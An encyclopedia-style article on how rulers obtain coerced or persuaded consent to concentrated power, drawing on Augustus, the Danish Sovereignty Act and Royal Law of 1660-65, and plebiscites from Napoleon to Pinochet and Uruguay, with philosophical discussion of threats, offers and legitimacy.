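# Coerced and persuaded consent to concentrated political power

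## What consent to concentrated power is, and why rulers seek it

A person or small group holds concentrated power when nobody else can effectively check or remove them. Many rulers have seized such power without asking for consent. Others had the force to seize it but still asked for a vote, a signed charter, an oath or a plebiscite (a popular vote, usually yes or no, on a ruler or on powers the ruler proposes). They obtained this consent through threats, payments, arguments and deception, often several at once. The Danish estates consented in 1660, the German parliament in 1933 and the French parliament in 1940. Consent to concentrated power has also been an issue in the control of nuclear weapons since 1945 and, more recently, of advanced AI.

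An early and well-documented case is that of Augustus, the first Roman emperor. He left an account of his own career, the *Res Gestae*, for public display after his death in AD 14. Near the end of it he wrote that in 28 and 27 BC, with the civil wars over, "by everyone's agreement I had power over everything", and that he then handed the state back to the senate and people. That is the translation in Judaism and Rome's *Res Gestae Divi Augusti, chapter 34* (2022), an entry in a database of ancient texts. In return the senate gave him the name Augustus. (Until then he had called himself Caesar, after his adoptive father Julius Caesar. Modern historians call the younger man Octavian.)

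The Latin inscription has a gap where the word for "had power" should be, and the nineteenth-century scholar Theodor Mommsen filled it with *potitus*, "having obtained". The older English translation, *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus, 34*, therefore has Augustus "receiving" absolute control by universal consent, as if somebody had granted it. A fragment from Antioch in Pisidia has since confirmed a different word, *potens*, "powerful". So Augustus claimed that he controlled everything and that everyone agreed to it, not that any assembly had voted him that control. According to *Judaism and Rome*, the only magistracy he held at the time was the consulship, which he shared with a colleague.

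Tacitus, in *The End of the Republic*, the opening of his *Annals*, gave a less flattering account about a century later. Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts, the people with cheap grain and everyone with peace, and gradually took over the work of the senate, the magistrates and the laws. Nobody opposed him, because the boldest men had died in battle or in the proscriptions (lists of political enemies whom anyone might kill), and the surviving nobles gained more wealth and rank the more readily they served. On this account, the "everyone" in the *Res Gestae* means everyone left after the likely refusers had died, and a ruler who asks for agreement at that point can get it unanimously without changing anybody's mind. Tacitus did allow that the provinces had decent reasons for accepting the change, since they had suffered from greedy officials and feuding grandees under the old system.

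Tacitus was explaining why the Romans agreed to Augustus's rule. Even a complete explanation of their motives would not settle whether their agreement gave him a right to rule, because people can accept a ruler out of greed or sincere admiration whether or not he deserves power.

### Ways of getting agreement

Formal consent is agreement in a recognised form, such as a vote, signature, oath, treaty or plebiscite, whatever the person giving it privately wants. People often formally agree to things they do not want. In *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus, 25*, Augustus wrote that before his last civil war, against his rival Mark Antony, the whole of Italy "voluntarily" swore allegiance to him and demanded him as its leader. He wrote that Spain, Gaul, Africa, Sicily and Sardinia swore the same oath. The oath was formal consent, but it is harder to tell how voluntary it was. Large numbers of his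 soldiers and veterans lived throughout Italy, and he excused the town of Bononia from swearing because of its old ties to Antony, which suggests that he expected everyone else to swear.

Coercion means getting someone to agree by threatening that, if they refuse, they will be worse off than they would otherwise be or are entitled to be. Suetonius gives an example in *The Life of Augustus, 26–35*. In 43 BC Octavian, aged nineteen, led his legions against Rome and sent a deputation to demand the consulship. When the senate hesitated, a centurion named Cornelius threw back his cloak, showed the hilt of his sword and said it would make Octavian consul if the senate did not. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes such threats from physical coercion, in which one person moves or confines another's body. Rulers who want to coerce a vote need threats, because voters must cast their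 votes themselves.

Inducement means getting someone to agree by offering a benefit they would otherwise lack and have no prior claim to. When Octavian came home from his victories, he gave 400 sesterces to every adult male citizen and later extended the gift to children, according to the ancient account in the Classical Association's *Ancient History A Level Roman Period Study Timespan 1* (2026). In the *Res Gestae*, reproduced in the University of Ferrara's *Monumentum Ancyranum (Res Gestae Divi Augusti)*, Augustus counted more than 300,000 discharged soldiers to whom he had given land or money. These grants are a less clear example of inducement, because men who had served for years on the promise of land could fairly have said they were owed it.

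Persuasion gives people reasons or information they can assess, while manipulation deceives them or exploits fear or bias in ways that bypass their judgment. Both appear in the historian Cassius Dio's account of the Senate session in 27 BC at which Octavian read out his resignation. Some senators already thought the old constitution bred strife, a reasonable inference from decades of civil war. A few knew that he did not mean to resign and applauded. Those who doubted him were afraid or unwilling to say so, and those who believed him could not show whatever pleasure they felt. In the end they all shouted for monarchy until they appeared to have forced it on him. His first act was to obtain a decree doubling his bodyguard's pay.

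Dio wrote more than two centuries after Augustus's resignation, and he can hardly have known what each group of senators privately thought. Suetonius believed that Augustus twice seriously considered restoring the republic, but decided against it because he would not have been safe in retirement and did not trust the populace with the state. If that is right, the resignation was less fraudulent than Dio claimed, and Augustus shared the senators' fear of chaos.

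### Telling a threat from an offer

A robber and a shopkeeper can both say "Do this, or that will follow," so the wording alone doesn't distinguish a threat from an offer. Most philosophers who work on this distinction start from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick and compare the proposal with a baseline situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a proposal sets out two outcomes, and it is a threat if the one the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. Otherwise, it is an offer.

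A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves someone worse off than they would normally be, and an offer if it does not. A robber makes a threat because people can normally keep their purses without being hurt. A customer who turns down a package holiday is no worse off than before the salesman called, so the holiday is an offer. By the same test, Cornelius made a threat, and the 400 sesterces were an offer. Political bargains often combine the two, such as promotion for those who accept and exile for those who refuse. The test counts these as threats because refusing still leaves the recipient worse off than normal.

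The word "normally" is ambiguous, because it can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since refusing leaves the slave no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

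Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion uses the moral baseline throughout, so the proposer must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. It also requires that she have no reasonable choice except to give in. This account handles the slave case well but has more trouble with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". On moralised views of this kind, the officer coerces nobody because his threat is legitimate, and Kiener reports that critics find this hard to accept. The definition of coercion avoids the problem by allowing either baseline, in the words "would be, or are entitled to be". The slave owner and the officer then both coerce, and whether the coercion was wrong is a separate question.

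Even so, some baselines remain disputed. David Zimmerman described a destitute person on an island who accepts work at a starvation wage. The job looks like an offer because it is better than destitution. But if the employer has been stopping anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman argued, the job should be compared with the life the islander would have had without that interference, and the offer is coercive if it falls short of that life. Defenders of the simpler view reply that the blockade is coercive but the job is still an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this disagreement may be mostly verbal.

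The case matters for politics because rulers often offer rescue from a danger they helped to make. Tacitus, for example, listed peace among Augustus's gifts. After nearly twenty years of intermittent civil war, most Romans must have expected more of it, so peace was a benefit compared with what they expected, but only the end of a wrong compared with what they were entitled to. On Zimmerman's baseline, whether it was a benefit depends on whether Rome would have had peace without Augustus, who had fought in five of those civil wars. That is hard to know, but Antony and others also had armies and would probably have gone on fighting without him. So the peace was probably partly a benefit and partly relief from a harm he had helped to cause, in proportions that nobody can now work out.

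The session of 27 BC is harder to classify as coercion, because on Dio's account Octavian threatened nobody. For Nozick, the coercer must communicate a credible claim about what will follow if the other person acts against his wishes, and the other person must hold back partly to avoid it. Cornelius met these conditions. In 27 BC the senators feared Octavian because of what they remembered. They had reason to, since Suetonius passes on a belief that Augustus presided at one revision of the senate's membership with armour under his tunic, a sword at his side and ten burly friends around his chair. Scott Anderson's looser account, as Kiener summarises it, fits this case better. On that account, one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to constrain what the other can do. This can cover cases where the ruler never mentions what people fear, but it also makes it harder to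 find any dealings between a ruler with an army and an assembly without one that are clearly free of coercion.

### Agreement and the right to rule

Legitimacy is the moral right to rule or to control something. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among subjects, officials or foreign states that a ruler has that right. When social scientists write simply "legitimacy", they usually mean the belief. They follow the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, quotes this line and observes that why people assent to power and whether they have reason to remain largely separate questions, the first for social science and the second for philosophy.

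Formal consent, such as a vote, can create perceived legitimacy even if every voter was terrified, provided enough other people do not know this or do not care. Whether it can create actual legitimacy depends on whether agreements made under threat are binding. Hobbes argued that they are, and Locke disagreed.

Rossi argues that even sincere beliefs in support of a hierarchy carry little weight when that hierarchy produced them, since the powerful are then judges in their own case. His example is someone raised by a patriarchal family to believe that "father knows best". Rome also fits this description. Tacitus complained that growing sycophancy scared good historians away from writing about Augustus's reign, and that terror falsified the histories of the next four emperors during their lifetimes. A Roman born after 27 BC might have sincerely believed in the emperor's right to rule, having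 heard little except praise of him.

### What a ruler with an army gains from a signature

In the mid-sixteenth century, the young French lawyer Étienne de La Boétie wrote a short *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which asks how one man can dominate millions. He pointed out that a tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body like anyone else, and depends on his subjects to spy and strike for him. In his account, five or six people have the ruler's ear, six hundred profit under them, six thousand under those, and so on down. He concluded that people could bring down a tyrant without fighting him if they stopped supporting him.

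The advice to stop obeying is weaker than it sounds, because those who still obey will punish anyone who stops alone. But the argument behind it explains well what rulers have to worry about. Augustus reported that about 500,000 citizens had sworn a military oath to him. One man cannot force that many soldiers to obey, so he has to rely on each of them expecting the others to obey.

A signature or a vote helps to create that expectation. An official who receives an order from a usurper has to decide whether to risk his life for the usurper or for the old government. If the senate has voted the usurper his office, the official can follow ordinary procedure instead of choosing, and he knows that his colleagues have the same excuse. Soldiers can tell themselves that they serve the state. Judges can go on applying the rules they know, because they usually ask whether the proper body made a law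 and seldom what frightened its members into making it. This cooperation is probably the largest gain from formal consent, and it explains why Octavian wanted the consulship from the senate in 43 BC when his legions could have taken the city regardless. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 46.47.1*, describes him afterwards thanking the senators as if they had willingly done him a favour, though he had got it by force and did not dare to enter the chamber without a guard.

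Consent also helps a ruler gain recognition abroad. Foreign governments need to know who can make binding agreements for a country, borrow in its name and draw on its money overseas. A vote gives governments that want to deal with a new ruler a respectable reason to do so. Augustus had little need for this, since few of his neighbours could refuse him, but it matters a good deal to a modern ruler who depends on trade and loans.

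Rulers also seek consent to spread the blame, since a parliament that has voted a man his powers will find it awkward to denounce what he does with them. In a speech Cassius Dio wrote for Cicero (*Roman History*, 45.22), Cicero complains that Antony got privileges out of the senators partly by persuasion and partly by compulsion, committed some of his outrages through them, and used the resources they had voted him against them. Cicero has to argue that this makes Antony more guilty, because his listeners might easily have concluded that they were accomplices and had better keep quiet.

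Public consent also makes it harder for opponents to act later. The senators who begged Octavian to stay could not easily say a year later that they had wanted him gone without admitting to cowardice or lying. Anyone hoping to organise resistance would have heard them shouting with the rest and could not have told which of them to approach. And once a few prominent opponents have given in, a waverer who expects to lose anyway has less reason to accept the consequences of refusing, an effect that formal models of voting make precise.

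Rulers who obtain consent this way lose information about who really supports them. After the victory over Julius Caesar's assassins at Philippi in 42 BC, the senate voted honours to the winners, and Cassius Dio remarked in *Roman History, 48.3* that the other side would have received the same honours if it had won. Two years earlier, the senators had voted Caesar an unusually large number of honours on a single day. Dio explained in *Roman History, 44.8* that they voted in his absence so that they would seem to be acting voluntarily. Only the senator Cassius and a few others voted against, and they came to no harm. Caesar then stayed seated when the senators came in a body to tell him the news, and the insult became one of the chief excuses for his murder. Cassius helped to lead the plot, so at least one vote against had been an honest warning, but according to ancient tradition there were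 more than sixty conspirators, many times the number who had voted no.

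## Denmark, 1660 to 1665: the estates sign away their power

Until 1660 Denmark was an elective monarchy in which a council of about twenty noblemen governed with the king. That autumn a meeting about taxes led to a change of constitution. By January the king was collecting signatures across the country to show that his subjects had freely given him absolute and hereditary power.

Frederick III, king of Denmark and Norway, had to sign a coronation charter (*håndfæstning*) when he came to the throne in 1648. In these charters, each new king accepted limits on his power in return for his election. In principle the estates, the legally recognised orders of society, elected the king, but the nobility had done so alone since the Reformation, according to *The Image of Crisis in the Danish Sovereignty Act (1661)* (Gottschalck, 2025). The nobles normally accepted the previous king's eldest son and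 used the charter to protect their own privileges, including exemption from tax and a monopoly of the highest offices. Frederick's charter was so strict that *Et møde tager en uventet drejning* ("A meeting takes an unexpected turn"), a chapter on the events of 1660, compares him to a day-to-day manager.

### War debt and locked gates

Frederick declared war on Sweden in 1657, lost, and had to give up a third of the kingdom to make peace. In August 1658 the Swedes attacked again, this time to annex what was left, and besieged Copenhagen. Frederick stayed in the city and showed himself on the ramparts under fire. He also promised the city's burghers, its independent traders and craftsmen, privileges equal to those of the nobility, because he needed the richer merchants' money. A Dutch fleet broke the blockade, the defenders beat off a night assault in February 1659, and the war ended in May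 1660.

The siege made the king very popular and weakened the nobles. Their privileges rested on their duty to defend the realm, and the burghers thought they had done this in the nobles' place, although Gottschalck points out that several noblemen fought in the siege. The first war had also destroyed the old army, which the nobility commanded. The new army was mostly foreign mercenaries under the king's command.

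The government could not afford to keep these soldiers, but it could not dismiss them without paying their arrears, and the treasury was empty. So the council had the king summon the nobility, clergy and burghers to Copenhagen to agree on new taxes. The council could have acted without the clergy and burghers, but it did not want to take the blame alone, according to *Et møde tager en uventet drejning*. Usurpers also seek consent partly to share the blame, as these Danish nobles did.

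The estates met in September and soon deadlocked over a proposed tax on everyday goods. The nobles claimed their usual exemption. The clergy would pay only if the nobles did, and the burghers, who had first refused outright, came to the same position. They may have expected the nobles to keep refusing, so that nobody would have to pay. Some burghers also wanted the estates to have a much larger role in government. Then the nobles agreed to the tax, and the clergy and burghers had to pay it without getting any of the reforms they wanted.

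On 8 October the clergy and burghers proposed making the crown hereditary. If the king's son succeeded automatically, the nobles would have no election at which to bargain. The proposal suited Frederick, and people at his court had secretly been in contact with those who drafted it and may have helped them. The nobles refused. Frederick declared a state of emergency, put the troops on alert and closed the city gates so that the nobles could not break up the meeting by leaving. On 13 October they accepted, partly in the hope of negotiating their old rights back later.

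### How heredity became absolute power

A king could be hereditary without being absolute. Sweden had a hereditary king and politically influential estates, and Gottschalck writes that the Danish representatives expected something similar. But the old charter was a contract between a king and his electors, and it made little sense without an election. On 17 October the estates gave it back to Frederick with his signature cut out. They could not agree on a replacement, so they left him to draft one. This seems to have resulted more from their disagreement than from any new threat, although his troops were still in the city.

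The next day some two hundred representatives knelt to Frederick one by one in front of the castle and swore loyalty to him as hereditary king. Erichsen's *Enevælde i Danmark-Norge* describes soldiers drawn up around the square and, at the end of the procession, four peasants fetched in a hurry from the nearby island of Amager. Only one of the four got to kiss the king's hand. Two days later Frederick went to collect the council's archive.

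At the ceremony the king had promised the estates a new "form of government", which many historians have taken to mean a written constitution. Sebastian Olden-Jørgensen argues in *Enevoldsarveregeringsakten og Kongeloven* that the phrase then meant something much smaller, such as rules for a regency or for the administration, and that the king used it to avoid promising the constitutional law the estates wanted. Olden-Jørgensen also examined two drafts of the document that followed. He found that they already contained a fully developed case for absolute monarchy a few days before 15 November, when the estates met again to confirm the change and latecomers took the oath. The king's advisers apparently did not tell the representatives what they were writing.

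The document that historians call the Sovereignty Act was ready on 10 January 1661, after the representatives had gone home. The king's secretaries wrote it in the name of the people who were to sign it. The signers declared that they had sworn to Frederick as their absolute lord, "unforced and without any kind of encouragement, request or demand from His Royal Majesty". They gave him the hereditary crown, "absolute government" and all the *jura majestatis*, the rights of majesty. In the political theory of the time, these included making laws, declaring war, levying taxes, and appointing and dismissing high officials.

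In October the estates had sworn to a hereditary king, but the act had them testify that they had already made him an absolute one. The king presented it as confirming the October oath, and Aarhus University describes it the same way. Anyone who refused to sign in January would therefore have seemed to be going back on his oath.

Frederick seems to have known that he could learn little from signatures about what the signers thought. He told his agent to report anyone who refused, as well as the expressions on people's faces as they signed. The large majority of the representatives signed. The signers also included many people who had not attended the meeting. Erichsen counts 183 nobles, 987 clergymen and 419 burghers. With Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands, the total was 2,297. The Norwegian signers included 406 free peasants, but nobody asked Denmark's peasants to sign, though they made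 up about four-fifths of its population. By the thinking of the time, their noble landlords represented them.

The order of events favoured Frederick, whether or not he had planned it. If he had asked for absolute power on 8 October, all three estates would probably have opposed him, since the burghers and clergy wanted more say in government and had no reason to give up the say they had. Instead, the estates divided over whether the crown should be hereditary, which let him use two of them against the nobles. Once the nobles had given way, he no longer needed the other two. By January the charter was gone, and the representatives were scattered across the country, so they could not consult one another before they signed.

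### The Royal Law of 1665

The act let later kings decide the succession in their wills, and the king's legal adviser, Dietrich Reinkingk, feared that one of them might divide the kingdom between his sons. He recommended a written law that nobody could change. He suggested calling it *lex regia*, the Roman jurists' name for a law by which the Roman people had supposedly transferred all their authority to the emperor. The name let Frederick claim a similar grant, which Augustus had not quite claimed in his own account of his career. Peder Schumacher, the king's young secretary, wrote the text, and Frederick signed it in November 1665.

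Under the Royal Law the king could make and interpret laws, wage war, levy taxes and customs, mint coins, and appoint and dismiss every official. He was the highest authority in the church and answered only to God. *The Royal Statutes*, a description of Frederick's own copy of the law by the Danish royal museum Kongernes Samling, lists three obligations: to worship according to the Lutheran Augsburg Confession, to keep the kingdom undivided, and not to diminish his own power. Coxe's *Travels in Denmark* explains that he could annul any law that he or his predecessors had made except the Royal Law.

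In the preamble Frederick again declared that the estates had given him all this without being forced and without his asking. He now added that they had been moved to give up their rights because God had saved the kingdom from the Swedes. The act of 1661 had given gratitude to the king as their motive and had barely mentioned God. Gottschalck suggests that Frederick had become less popular since then, so the estates' wishes no longer seemed a sufficient basis for his power. Schumacher's Latin draft also stated that all the estates had agreed by acclamation and under heavenly inspiration. The official Danish version is more restrained and leaves out the common agreement.

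The repeated "unforced" suggests that the king's lawyers expected force to count against the transfer. If they had relied on Hobbes, who held that covenants made from fear are binding, they would not have needed the word. The English had also beheaded Charles I in 1649, which showed Frederick what could happen to a king whose subjects rejected his authority. Yet he kept the Royal Law, which recorded the Danes' free consent, locked in his archive. Most Danes had not read it before it was printed in 1709, forty-four years later, under his grandson.

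### Molesworth's version

The best-known account in English, Robert Molesworth's *An Account of Denmark* (1694), is hostile. Molesworth, a former English envoy to Copenhagen, published it as a warning to his countrymen and said he had the story from eyewitnesses and some of the plotters. In his telling, the nobles were at a funeral dinner when an officer whispered that the gates were shut. They asked the town major whether they were going to be massacred. He calmly answered that he thought there was no danger, and they immediately sent word that they would agree to everything. People who had been close to King Frederick told Molesworth that the king was wavering and would have asked for less if the nobles had shown a little courage. Only one senator, Gersdorff, spoke up at the homage, saying he trusted that the king would not govern "after the Turkish manner".

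Modern historians agree with much of this account. They also describe secret dealings between the court and the leaders of the clergy and burghers, and *Et møde tager en uventet drejning* calls the result a coup. But Molesworth wrote that the commoners offered Frederick absolute power from the start and that the whole change was completed in four days. The oath he printed is evidence against this, because those who swore it promised to serve as an "Hereditary Subject" should, and it does not mention unlimited power. He also described the old Denmark as a free country where even peasants had once had a voice in choosing the king, but for more than a century before 1660 only the nobles had chosen him. The burghers and clergy therefore had less liberty to lose than Molesworth supposed, which makes their conduct look less foolish.

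Molesworth described the results as ruinous taxes, decaying towns and a nobility too poor to keep up its houses. Erichsen finds that after a difficult start none of the absolute kings became a despot, and that they generally listened to their ministers and did not interfere with the courts. They could both be largely right, because Molesworth saw only the first three decades of a system that lasted almost two centuries. He was also using Denmark as an example to support an argument. *Robert Molesworth and Gothic Liberty*, the introduction to a modern edition, presents him as diagnosing what goes wrong in commonwealths. *Denmark vindicated*, a reply that cataloguers attribute to Jodocus Crull, came out within the year.

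Historians still disagree about whether Frederick planned the coup before the meeting or took opportunities as they arose. Olden-Jørgensen and Gottschalck think he planned it. Some of the evidence comes from poetry published during and after the meeting. Poets writing in Latin already knew, well before the act, that Denmark had an absolute king, though readers without Latin could still have been in doubt. This supports the view that the court knew what the outcome would be and ordinary representatives did not, but it does not show when the king made his decision.

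### What moved each estate

Frederick coerced the nobles into giving up their right to elect the king. They were entitled to refuse and to go home, and he stopped them from leaving to make them agree. Nobody named a penalty, but that hardly matters because they were shut inside a fortified city with his army. By contrast, they agreed to pay the tax before he closed the gates, under ordinary political pressure, and they had a weak case for refusing.

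The burghers and clergy willingly supported hereditary monarchy. They resented the nobles and admired the king, with decent reasons for both. They also hoped for new privileges, which looks like inducement, though Frederick already owed the burghers of Copenhagen theirs. He had promised them during the siege, and the burghers had done their part. If he was withholding the privileges to get something more, he was threatening to keep what he owed them. It is unclear whether he did so deliberately. The two estates' willing support extended only to hereditary monarchy, and if Olden-Jørgensen is right about the king's intentions, he got even that partly by manipulation.

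In January 1661 all three estates faced a milder form of the pressure the nobles had faced in October. The king had the army, and the estates' privileges still depended on him. Gottschalck concludes that they had no choice but to sign. That may slightly overstate the pressure on the burghers and clergy, because some of them probably still preferred an absolute king to a return of noble rule. But the agent's instructions make it impossible to tell who signed willingly and who signed out of fear.

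### Signing for a thousand generations

Absolute monarchy lasted until 1814 in Norway and 1848 in Denmark, where a free constitution replaced it in June 1849. The Royal Law was supposed to hold "for a thousand generations". Its long survival is weak evidence that later Danes accepted it, because they had little chance to object. The law prescribed the severest punishment for anyone who encroached on the king's power, and Schumacher himself was imprisoned under it in 1676. In 1799 the government banished the writer P. A. Heiberg for his satires. From Paris he published *Précis historique et critique de la constitution de la monarchie danoise* (1820), with the line "Something is rotten in the state of Denmark" from *Hamlet* on the title page. The Danish government banned his later book about the events of 1660.

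The signers of 1661 could perhaps give away their own rights, but it is harder to see how they could give away those of people born a century later. If they could, the Danes had no right to their constitution of 1849, since the Royal Law forbade every future king to give up any of his power. According to *Lex Regia (Konge-Lov)*, an unofficial translation of what remains in force of that law, the constitution repealed the king's absolute power but kept the articles on the succession. Denmark then had a hereditary king who shared power with an elected parliament, which is much closer to what the estates thought they were agreeing to in October 1660.

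## Plebiscites from Napoleon to Pinochet: asking the people after the fact

Frederick III collected about 2,300 signatures, most of them from people of some standing. After the French Revolution that number would have looked very small, because the revolutionaries held that authority came from the whole nation. So when General Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in France in 1799, he put his new constitution to a vote of all adult men, though he was already governing by then.

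The Roman jurist Gaius defined a plebiscite as whatever the plebs, the common people, ordered and established. In *L'adhésion plébiscitaire*, Bluche (2024) notes that the word later became an insult in France, where opponents of Charles de Gaulle used it against his referendums from 1958 onwards. Bonaparte is largely responsible for this change. *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* argues that the theory that a leader can draw authority from plebiscites emerged mainly to justify Bonaparte's.

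### How a vote on an accomplished fact works

Penadés and Velasco (2023) point out in *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* that the executive controls both the question and the timing of a plebiscite. Voters can only answer the question the ruler asks. In December 1851 Bonaparte's nephew, Louis-Napoleon, asked the French whether they wanted to maintain his authority and give him the powers to draw up a constitution along lines he had already announced. Voters who liked him as president but wanted to keep the existing constitution could not say so.

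Voters also have to guess what would follow a "no". If a president loses an election, the other candidate takes office, but a coup leader who loses a plebiscite still has the army, and nobody knows who would govern in his place. A voter who thinks the coup was a crime may reasonably vote yes because he fears a civil war more. His yes is sincere, but he is comparing the ruler with chaos because the coup removed the better alternatives.

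People are also easier to pressure when others can see how they vote. In 1953 the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, held a referendum on dissolving parliament in which supporters and opponents had to go to separate polling places. Officials reported that more than 99 percent had voted yes. Rulers can get a similar result with signed registers, or with a secret ballot that voters believe isn't secret.

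The people who count the votes usually owe their jobs to the ruler. Even when the count is honest, the result depends on the rules for winning. Poland's communist government lost a referendum on reform in 1987 although about two-thirds of those who voted said yes. Its own law required the approval of half of all eligible voters, and too many had stayed at home.

### France, 1800: three million votes

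Bonaparte took power in November 1799, when his soldiers drove the deputies out of their chamber. The constitution that followed in December named him First Consul, so a vote for it was also a vote for him. The government brought it into force on 25 December, before most of the country had voted on it.

Local officials opened registers in which each man signed his name for or against, and anyone could read them afterwards, including the police. In February 1800 the government announced 3,011,007 votes in favour and 1,562 against, or about one "no" for every 1,900 "yes" votes.

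The historian Claude Langlois compared the announced result with the returns in the archives and reported in 1972 that only about 1.5 million people had voted yes. The interior ministry, under Bonaparte's brother Lucien, had raised the totals of the departments (France's administrative districts) and then added roughly half a million votes for the army, whose soldiers had not voted individually.

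The ministry invented turnout but did not need to invent a favourable proportion, because hardly anyone was willing to sign an open register against a general who had just taken over the state. The registers could not make people come, however. About 1.8 million had officially approved the radical constitution of 1793, so an honest figure would have shown Bonaparte to be less popular than the Jacobins. Many of the absentees may have stopped believing that votes mattered. As Crook points out in *The Resistible Rise of Napoleon Bonaparte*, the previous government had promised before the elections of 1798 to annul any results it disliked. Others stayed away out of hostility. CHNM's *Abstention Rate in Napoleonic Plebiscites*, a map based on Bluche's research, marks the regions where more than 80 percent abstained. According to the accompanying note, support for Napoleon was weakest in the west,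 long a home of royalist revolt.

In 1802 Bonaparte asked to be made consul for life, and the official yes vote was a little over 3.5 million. Historians generally think this count was much closer to the truth than the one in 1800. If so, his real vote had more than doubled in two years, after he had made peace abroad and come to terms with the Church, but the published figures showed only a modest rise because fraud had inflated the 1800 count.

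### France, December 1851: a coup and a popular president

Louis-Napoleon had a better claim to popularity than his uncle had in 1800, having won the contested presidential election of 1848 with about three-quarters of the vote. But the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and he could not get the three-quarters majority in the National Assembly needed to change it. On 2 December 1851 his troops occupied Paris and his police arrested leading deputies and generals. More than 200 other deputies met to declare him deposed, and soldiers arrested them too. Troops then killed several hundred people in Paris, and risings broke out in the provinces. The government put some thirty departments under martial law and eventually arrested or prosecuted more than 26,000 people.

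The vote took place on 20 and 21 December. Louis-Napoleon had at first ordered voting in open registers, but after protests he gave civilians a secret ballot. It offered little secrecy, because voters had to bring their own ballot papers. Officials handed out papers marked "yes", while anyone who printed or distributed "no" papers risked arrest. The official result was about 7.4 million votes for "yes" and 640,000 for "no".

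Much of that majority was probably genuine. Louis-Napoleon was popular in the countryside, and the risings had frightened property owners who might otherwise have objected more to the coup. The best evidence of his popularity is the election of 1848, when voters could choose another candidate and nobody was in prison for campaigning for one. The vote of 1851 adds little to that evidence. But people who wanted him as president in 1848 had not agreed to let him abolish the Assembly and write the next constitution himself.

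### Chile: the same ruler wins and then loses

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a military coup in September 1973. He ruled with a junta, a committee of the heads of the armed forces and police. In *Los mecanismos de democracia directa y su uso en contextos autocráticos*, Velasco Monje describes him as first among equals, at least in theory. In January 1978 he held a "national consultation" that asked for support against a vague foreign threat and decided no policy. According to Penadés and Velasco, he partly wanted to establish his superiority over the other generals. In its leaflets, the underground opposition told people, "Do not say YES when you mean NO".

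In September 1980 Pinochet put a new constitution to the vote and officially won with about 67 percent. Chile had no electoral rolls, because the regime had destroyed them after the coup, and blank ballots counted as yes. According to Swissinfo's *What Chile’s 1988 referendum can teach democrats today*, the ballot paper set the word "yes" inside the national emblem, a state of emergency prevented any free campaign, and in some places more people voted than were eligible. The political scientist Claudio Fuentes Saavedra documented these excess votes, which officials could hardly have hidden if there had been electoral rolls.

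The constitution gave Pinochet eight more years in power and then required another yes-or-no vote on whether the junta's candidate should govern for the next eight. Penadés and Velasco cite research showing that he had several ways to avoid standing, including stepping aside for another candidate. They also cite a contemporary's remark that he "lived in a world of make-believe" in which he would win.

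On 5 October 1988 he lost, with about 55 percent against him and 43 percent for him. Several things had changed since 1980.

Chile now had a voter register, and the opposition worked hard to get people onto it. Matilde Mercado Girard, who at sixteen handed out leaflets urging people to register, told Swissinfo that every new voter reduced the share of the total that Pinochet could manipulate. The opposition parties, which had reorganised after years underground, had the right to watch the polling stations and ran their own count. Mercado Girard spent polling day carrying tallies up and down stairs. Foreign advice also helped. In 1986 NDI, an American institute that supports democratic parties abroad, and Venezuela's two main parties brought Chilean politicians to Caracas to meet people who had been through transitions elsewhere, including some from the Philippines, where volunteers had just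 run their own count of an election that Ferdinand Marcos tried to steal.

The "no" campaign also got fifteen minutes of television a night for the last month. The slot was late in the evening and most of the media still favoured Pinochet, but the opposition used it well. Its broadcasts were cheerful, promised that joy was coming, and treated policemen as fellow Chileans. Fear had kept people from learning what their neighbours thought, but in the months before the vote people began to meet one another at protests.

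On the night of the 1988 plebiscite, the official news claimed that Pinochet was winning, though the opposition's count showed him losing. A television channel then switched to a cartoon. General Fernando Matthei, the head of the air force and a member of the junta, told reporters on his way into the presidential palace that the "no" had won. Matthei later said that Pinochet then asked the junta for emergency powers and the other commanders refused. The government confirmed the result at about two in the morning.

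The parallel count made it hard to cheat undetected, but detection matters only if someone with power objects. Venezuela's opposition also collected its own tallies in the 2024 presidential election, and Nicolás Maduro's government still insisted that he had won. In Chile, other generals were ready to accept defeat. The division in the junta was therefore probably the most important of the changes, although Matthei would have had much less evidence to cite without the register and the count.

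Uruguay's experience suggests that television time mattered least. In November 1980, less than three months after Pinochet's victory, Uruguay's military government held a vote on a constitution too. It gave its opponents little or no chance to campaign and kept the left banned, yet it lost by 58 to 42 percent, according to *Uruguay, Plebiscites*. Handelman, in *Politics and Plebiscites*, explains that the government could not convince people that the promised return to civilian rule would be more than cosmetic, and that the old parties opposed it almost unanimously. The generals let the result stand, and ordinary Uruguayans had learned that they were not alone in their opposition.

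### How often rulers lose, and why they ask

Defeats like these are rare. Penadés and Velasco report that more than 41 percent of the authoritarian regimes in a standard dataset held at least one referendum, and that dictators who call plebiscites "almost never lose". The political scientist Robin Gut, whom Swissinfo interviewed, cites votes that autocracies lost in Uruguay in 1980, Poland in 1987, Chile in 1988 and Zimbabwe in 2000. Democracy followed in the first three countries, but Robert Mugabe stayed in power in Zimbabwe for another seventeen years.

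Penadés and Velasco argue that a plebiscite helps even a ruler who expects to win, because it makes it harder for opponents to coordinate, whether they are generals planning a coup or citizens planning a strike. A lopsided result shows the generals that the ruler controls the state machinery well enough to produce one. A well-chosen question can also divide them. Francisco Franco asked Spaniards to approve a future monarchy along with his own continued rule, which made that rule easier for royalist officers to tolerate. Citizens cannot tell whom it is safe to approach about resisting, just as anyone who had heard the Roman senators shouting for Octavian could not. A plebiscite has these effects even if nobody believes the exact figure.

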